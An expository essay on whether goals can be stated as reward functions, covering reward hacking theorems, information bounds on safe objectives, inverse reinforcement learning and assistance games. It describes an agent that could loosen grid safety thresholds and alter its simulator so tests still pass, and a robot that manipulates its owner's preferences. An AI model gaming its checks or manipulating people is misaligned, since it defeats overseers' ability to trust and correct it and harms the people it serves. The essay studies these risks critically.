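Two different reward functions can make the same plan best. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and gives herself a point for every second by which she beats the previous day's time. If she only gains points, her best plan is to alternate between slow and fast days and collect points every second day. If she also loses a point for every second by which she slows down, the gains and losses cancel over each cycle, and the points no longer change which plan is best. Engineers use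 the same principle, called potential-based shaping, to reward a learner for progress without changing its goal.

Even when two ways of stating a goal mean the same thing, one may be easier to use. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. These lead to much the same behaviour, but planning one dish is an easier way to start than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

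The theorems address whether a particular form of reward function can express given preferences. Abel and colleagues assume that Alice already knows which policies are acceptable, and Bowling and colleagues assume someone who can compare any two gambles. Neither result explains how people form such preferences, or what to do when they have none. The kitchen owner who hasn't decided where her spices should go has no preference about that yet, so a more expressive language wouldn't help her state one.

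A reward function that ranks policies correctly in one environment may rank them wrongly in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. An engineer who doesn't know where a robot will be used may therefore be unable to write a reward function for it, even with a complete list of acceptable policies for each place.

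### Is fitness a reward?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the reward hypothesis is one of three assumptions that have shaped the field and need re-examination. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) respond that evolution doesn't maximise an objective function but works more like an exam with a pass mark, which any organism passes if it survives long enough to reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers pass in very different ways, and neither is a better solution. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that the completeness axiom fails for evolution, the process that gave animals their goals.

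But the axiom is about the preferences of a single agent or designer, and a grasshopper never chooses between being a grasshopper and being grass. Selection also does more than set a minimum standard, as Hamidi and Deacon accept, because within a species it still favours variants that leave more copies.

Hamidi and Deacon make a stronger argument about individual animals. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and acidity within lethal limits all at once, and they treat these limits as constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible with an average risk of death of at most 5% a day. A meadow offers 2 units of food and no risk, and a forest offers 10 units and a 10% risk. The forest exceeds the limit, so the meadow is better. Now suppose that on half of all days, at random, a storm forces the animal to stay in the meadow. If it goes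 to the forest on the other days, it averages 6 units at a risk of 5%, which is within the limit and more than the 2 units it would get by always staying in the meadow. Adding the same chance of the meadow to both options reverses the preference, which breaks independence.

An animal that treated each percentage point of risk as equivalent to losing a fixed amount of food would never reverse its preference in this way. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of the world. This suggests that the brain uses several signals, but it doesn't show whether the brain trades them off against each other or keeps each within a limit.

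Programmers can turn fitness into a reward in a simulation. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), an agent earns a reward for every step that an agent sharing its genetic material stays alive, in proportion to how similar their genes are. The program can compare all the agents' genes at every step, which a grasshopper can't do.

Natural selection also lacks the recursion that makes rewards useful for learning, so it can assign credit only through survival. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a learner can trace a late success back to the early actions behind it. *AGAR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the evolution of computer programs, points out that no such equation connects a parent's fitness with its child's, because a child is a new individual and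 not a state that its parent reached by acting.

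## Why some goals resist formal statement

The hospital could state its corridor goal because it knew exactly what it wanted and could capture it in a reward that took account of the previous step. Engineers usually have to settle for a reward that only approximates their goal. Four arguments suggest that an approximation may not be good enough, or that some goals are impossible to state. They concern small errors in a reward, the amount of information a goal contains, the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour, and the ability to see what matters in a new situation.

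### Small errors in a reward

Suppose the kitchen owner values a spotless kitchen at 1, a passable one at 0.5 and a wrecked one at 0, while her robot's reward function gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order, but they can favor different actions. Say the robot must choose between a light clean, which always leaves the kitchen passable, and strong chemicals, which leave it spotless 45% of the time and wreck it otherwise. The chemicals have an expected value of 0.45 on both scales, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will use them, even though the owner would be better off with the light clean.

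| Plan | Value to the owner | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Light clean | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Strong chemicals | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The owner would choose the light clean, but a robot trained on the proxy will learn to use the chemicals.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if an agent can choose any possible policy, every useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

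One version of the proof works like the kitchen example. A robot can mix its best and worst policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start. The owner values a passable kitchen as much as a 50% chance of the best result, but under the proxy it is worth only a 40% chance. At any chance in between, such as 45%, the owner prefers the passable kitchen, while the coin toss scores higher under the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if the two percentages match for every policy, and the two reward functions would then rank all policies identically.

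Many robots can't toss a coin once and remember the result, because their actions depend only on their current state. For them, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Small changes to its policy let the robot shift these counts in any feasible direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward rank all such shifts alike, some shift raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. This is true even among policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, because the robot can still make small adjustments among them.

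An agent with the right reward but a wrong model of the world can still prefer a plan that does well in its simulation and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers this case in a wider theory, from which it also derives the same theorem.

The usual reply is to limit the robot's choices. If it only decides which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally, a reward for the attic and the bedroom never reverses her ranking. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful, imperfect proxy exists for any finite set of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that excludes a degenerate case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a proof for just two policies,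 a reference policy and the one that is best under a repaired reward. These results are of limited practical help because engineers still have to find the safe proxy, and training a neural network moves through an enormous range of policies.

A better reply is that the theorem counts even tiny reversals. If a proxy is never off by more than 0.1 for any outcome, switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can lower the true value to the owner by at most 0.2. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

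The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that serious harm is likely. The harm depends on the size of the errors, which engineers know only for outcomes they have examined. In the kitchen example, nobody had examined outcomes where everything was swept into a drawer. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

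### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that errors in consequentialist objectives become more dangerous as agents become more capable. These objectives score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, so engineers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is also free to use methods they would never have considered.

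In their model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and sends the agent a message about it. The agent builds a proxy reward from the message. It then learns exactly how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected result below some threshold between the expected results of two kinds of ignorant agent. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that pursues a random reward function. It is far more dangerous because it might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern. In this model, the danger comes from competence, and an agent that did nothing would be safer.

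The simplest version of the model has only safe outcomes, worth 1, and unsafe ones, worth 0. A fraction $q$ of outcomes is safe. The agent can bring about any given outcome with probability $p$, and the designer doesn't know which ones will be possible. To achieve an expected value of at least $v$, where $v$ is greater than $q$, the message needs at least

$$k \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

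bits. The expression in brackets measures how much the message must improve on a random choice of outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer also has to provide alternatives. If only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, the agent will go through about a thousand of its favourites before it finds one it can bring about, so the outcomes near the top of its list need to be safe too.

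If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants an expected value of 0.5, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If one outcome in a thousand is attainable, the message then needs about 4,000 bits, which would fit in a short email. If one in a billion is attainable, it needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome is the entire future record of the agent's prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. If the proxy counts power cuts and passed simulation tests, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't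 list every such trick in advance.

The estimate of terabytes is doubtful. Specifying one complete future takes far more information than choosing a safe one, just as describing every crumb on a counter takes longer than asking for a clean one. The bracketed expression in the formula grows with the logarithm of $1/q$. With $v$ at 0.5, it reaches a terabyte only if $q$, the fraction of safe outcomes, is about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare, but the length of the logs doesn't show that they are.

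The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's values are more connected than that, and someone who learns that the owner dislikes broken glass learns something about many possible states of a kitchen. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes form groups, with the same value throughout a group and unrelated values in different groups. The bound can stay as large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. But this version allows no generalisation between groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

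The model also assumes that the objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, a designer can watch the agent and correct it, and the agent can learn what people want by asking questions or observing its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues expect this to reduce how much the original message must convey, but they have no theorem about when it prevents a catastrophe.

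Finally, the agent in the model optimises its proxy perfectly. To see what happens with less optimisation, Marklund and colleagues let the agent choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{proxy reward}] - D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is a uniform choice among the best policies available without information about the environment or the goal, and $D$ measures how far $P$ is from $P_0$. A larger $\lambda$ lets the agent move further from these harmless policies to pursue the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very short message can produce better results than $P_0$, for some proxy and some value of $\lambda$. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The only further condition is that some of the policies in $P_0$ may turn out better than others.

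The proof doesn't show how to find the right $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Real training doesn't optimise perfectly, which may keep a system short of that point but doesn't guarantee it.

Most current systems also stop learning before people use them, so they don't search for the best possible policy during use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems could still behave as if they did. Their model gives a good reason to worry about a very capable agent with a fixed objective, but its bound depends on quantities nobody has measured.

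### What behaviour leaves open

Designers who can't write down a goal might instead let a machine infer it by watching people, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Standard methods assume that people choose the best actions for their goals, apart from random errors. But many human errors are systematic, so the machine has to work out what people want and, at the same time, how well they pursue it.

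Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle both questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. For any planner $p$, they define a reversed planner $-p$, which does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. It follows that

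$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

The two minus signs cancel, so a perfect pursuer of a reward acts exactly like a perfect avoider of its negative.

Suppose a woman plays a lot of chess and usually wins. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and plays well, but others also fit all her moves:

| Her goal | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, with some human lapses |
| To lose | Badly for her purpose, with lapses to match |
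| None | She makes these moves whatever her goal is |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | By picking the move with the highest immediate reward |

Watching more games won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what she would do in every situation. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) make a similar point about the last explanation in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*. Any course of events maximises a function that gives 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything else, but this function is useless as an objective because nobody knows it beforehand.

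Learners often avoid this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so the explanation that the woman wants to lose is about as simple as the one that she wants to win. The explanation without a goal is even simpler, because it only has to describe her behaviour, while a sensible explanation must also specify which of her moves are mistakes.

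That can take a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, which had no bearing on the price. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how much the irrelevant number affected each offer. The proof about reversed goals is solid, but Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible explanations are more complex as a conjecture, supported mainly by examples.

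People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One example is that a player who wins most of her games probably wants to win. Some of these assumptions may be innate, since Spelke's core knowledge includes the expectation that agents pursue goals.

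A language model might learn these assumptions from text, along with other human priors. The theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too, and a perverse reader could interpret every statement about what somebody wanted as its opposite. But the model only has to learn which interpretation people would give, not prove that it is correct, and training it to predict text rewards this.

This makes the reversed explanation a poor reason to expect trouble from current language models. But it doesn't help where people interpret behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same actions, and another in which question order changed the values people reported holding. In such cases, a machine has to adopt somebody's assumptions, and it can't determine whose to adopt from more observations.

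Examining how a person reaches her decisions might sometimes reveal her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. If she wants the money, she may have called because her cards are probably better. If she wants Bob to win and be flattered, she may have called because his confident manner convinced her that he would beat her. Her action is the same, but one calculation uses the cards and the other uses his manner. An observer who could read the calculation and understood what each part of it stood for would know which goal she had. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a human brain.

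### Deciding what is relevant

So far, the difficulty has been identifying a goal among possibilities that someone could in principle describe. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) go further in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, arguing that organisms can take advantage of new opportunities for action, which they call affordances, in a way that no algorithm can. A drinking glass, for example, can hold water, but it can also be used to trap a wasp or draw a circle.

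Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to cognition in general. Together, the two papers' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can apply rules of inference to it.
2. To do this, it has to recognise what is relevant, including what the things around it could be used for.
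3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
4. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
5. So no algorithm can do everything that organisms do when they recognise what is relevant.

The abstract of the talk *Cognition is a Form of Agency, not Computation* calls this ability "beyond formalization" and attributes it to all organisms, including bacteria. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that it arises because living things continually manufacture themselves. In his view, this lets them set their own goals, which algorithms can't do.

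The first three steps are plausible, and the first fits Simon's account of the architect. The fourth is the weakest, because a procedure can work without a list of its possible results. Nobody can list every English sentence, but a short program with a few grammar rules can produce sentences nobody has written before.

A defender could answer that the grammar fixes in advance what counts as a sentence, while a new use for a glass may depend on a purpose nobody has had yet. But people generally describe new purposes in words they already know, and a program can also combine old words in new ways. The defender would need to show that a program could never come to represent some uses, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can list every use.

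Computationalists have other replies. A blog review of the 2024 paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that the argument considers only classical notions of computation. It proposes that a broader notion, which includes less conventional ways of processing information, could account for relevance. A more general reply is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of an organism's chemistry would reproduce its behaviour, including its discovery of new uses. This assumes that such a simulation is possible, which most scientists would probably accept in principle, although nobody has done it for a whole animal. Jaeger could respond that a simulated organism doesn't really manufacture itself, but that would no longer be a difference in what the organism can do.

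Current systems provide some evidence against the claim about behaviour, that algorithms can't work out what is relevant. GPT-6 Astra did well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a model has to find out for itself which objects matter and what counts as winning. The coding models that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck also found an indirect use for a familiar tool. But people designed the games with a definite way to win and wrote the tests for the programs, so success was well defined even though the models weren't always told how to achieve it.

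Whether a machine can have goals of its own is a separate question. In the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter argues that a language model's parameters and context already give it the internal history that the 2022 paper says machines lack. This is a fair reply if history means memory, but it doesn't address self-manufacture, since a model doesn't build or repair the computer it runs on. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures are a better counterexample because, although they didn't manufacture themselves in Jaeger's sense either, they learned to pursue things no programmer had chosen for them.

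Engineers may not need to settle this question. A kitchen robot has to notice that the dough is rising and that somebody is still drinking the tea, but it doesn't need purposes of its own. If it can't work out what matters in an unfamiliar kitchen, it can ask someone who knows.

### Leaving the objective open

An assistance game builds this kind of asking into the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has a probability distribution over the possible rewards and updates it as it watches and listens to her. At each point, it tries to maximise

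$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is what the person wants, $b$ is the robot's current belief about $\theta$, and $R_\theta$ is the reward if $\theta$ is correct. The robot's formal objective includes the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal.

Suppose the robot finds a sheet of paper on the counter. Throwing it away is worth 1 if it is rubbish and −20 if it is an unpaid bill. Leaving it there is worth 0. The robot can also ask, which subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts the owner.

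| Chance that it is rubbish | Throw it away | Leave it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 |

At 90% confidence, the robot should ask. At 99.9%, it should throw the paper away, and the two options are equally good at 99.5%. Nobody had to write a rule about when to ask, because asking is worthwhile whenever the answer could prevent a serious enough mistake.

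This improves on a fixed score, but it requires the engineers to formalise other things. They have to choose the range of possible rewards, and if none of them depends on noise, the robot will never ask about the sleeping baby. They also need a model of how the owner's words and actions reveal what she wants, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. If the model is wrong, the robot can become confident about the wrong goal and stop asking.

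Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an uncertain agent may have a reason to change what a person wants. Suppose the owner would get a value of 0.80 if the robot left her alone. It could instead manipulate her into pursuing something easy to satisfy. By her present goals this would be worth 0.795, but by the new goal it would be worth 1. If the robot gives even a 5% probability to the idea that the new goal would then be her true one, manipulation has an expected value of

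$$0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.795\approx 0.805$$

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. Engineers would have to rule this out separately, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

Economists have studied a similar problem in human agreements. An incomplete contract doesn't specify what each side should do in every situation, usually because nobody can foresee them all. A builder's contract may not mention what to do about an old well under the foundations, but the builder will probably stop and call the client. If they disagree, they can renegotiate, or a court can use custom and common sense to decide what the contract implied. In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed treating a reward function as an incomplete contract. On that view, engineers shouldn't expect to write a complete reward function, and they also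 need some equivalent of the customs and courts that fill the gaps in human contracts.

In a related proposal, Kloumann and Tygert suggest that developers imitate the legal system, which prohibits certain actions and reacts when something goes wrong, instead of trying to calculate the best outcome for everyone. They think no single number can capture the values of different people, partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. Some want the same rules for everyone, others want similar results, and the two are often incompatible. Kloumann and Tygert accept that a simple objective may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. Reacting afterwards works well when people notice the harm in time and can undo it, but it offers much less protection against a nationwide blackout.

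### Costly, underdetermined or impossible

Some of these obstacles mainly reflect limits on data and effort. With more examples, better measurements and more frequent corrections, engineers can shrink the errors in a proxy and give an agent more information about what people value. The proxy may never match those values perfectly, but a kitchen robot doesn't need it to. A very capable agent in charge of a power grid could need more accuracy than engineers can practically achieve, and Marklund and colleagues' model is an attempt to calculate what that accuracy would require.

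Other goals are underdetermined, meaning the available facts fit several answers. Someone has to add an assumption about how behaviour reveals goals, or make a decision. The owner can decide where her spices should go, but a society that disagrees about fairness needs a procedure for deciding, and people may disagree about the procedure too. More data of the same kind won't resolve these cases, although it can show people what they disagree about.

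Only the argument about relevance is meant to show that formalisation is impossible for any algorithm, however much data and computing power it has. Roli, Jaeger and their co-authors give good reasons why nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance. They haven't shown that a machine can't discover such considerations as it works, and recent models have begun to discover them in games and programming.
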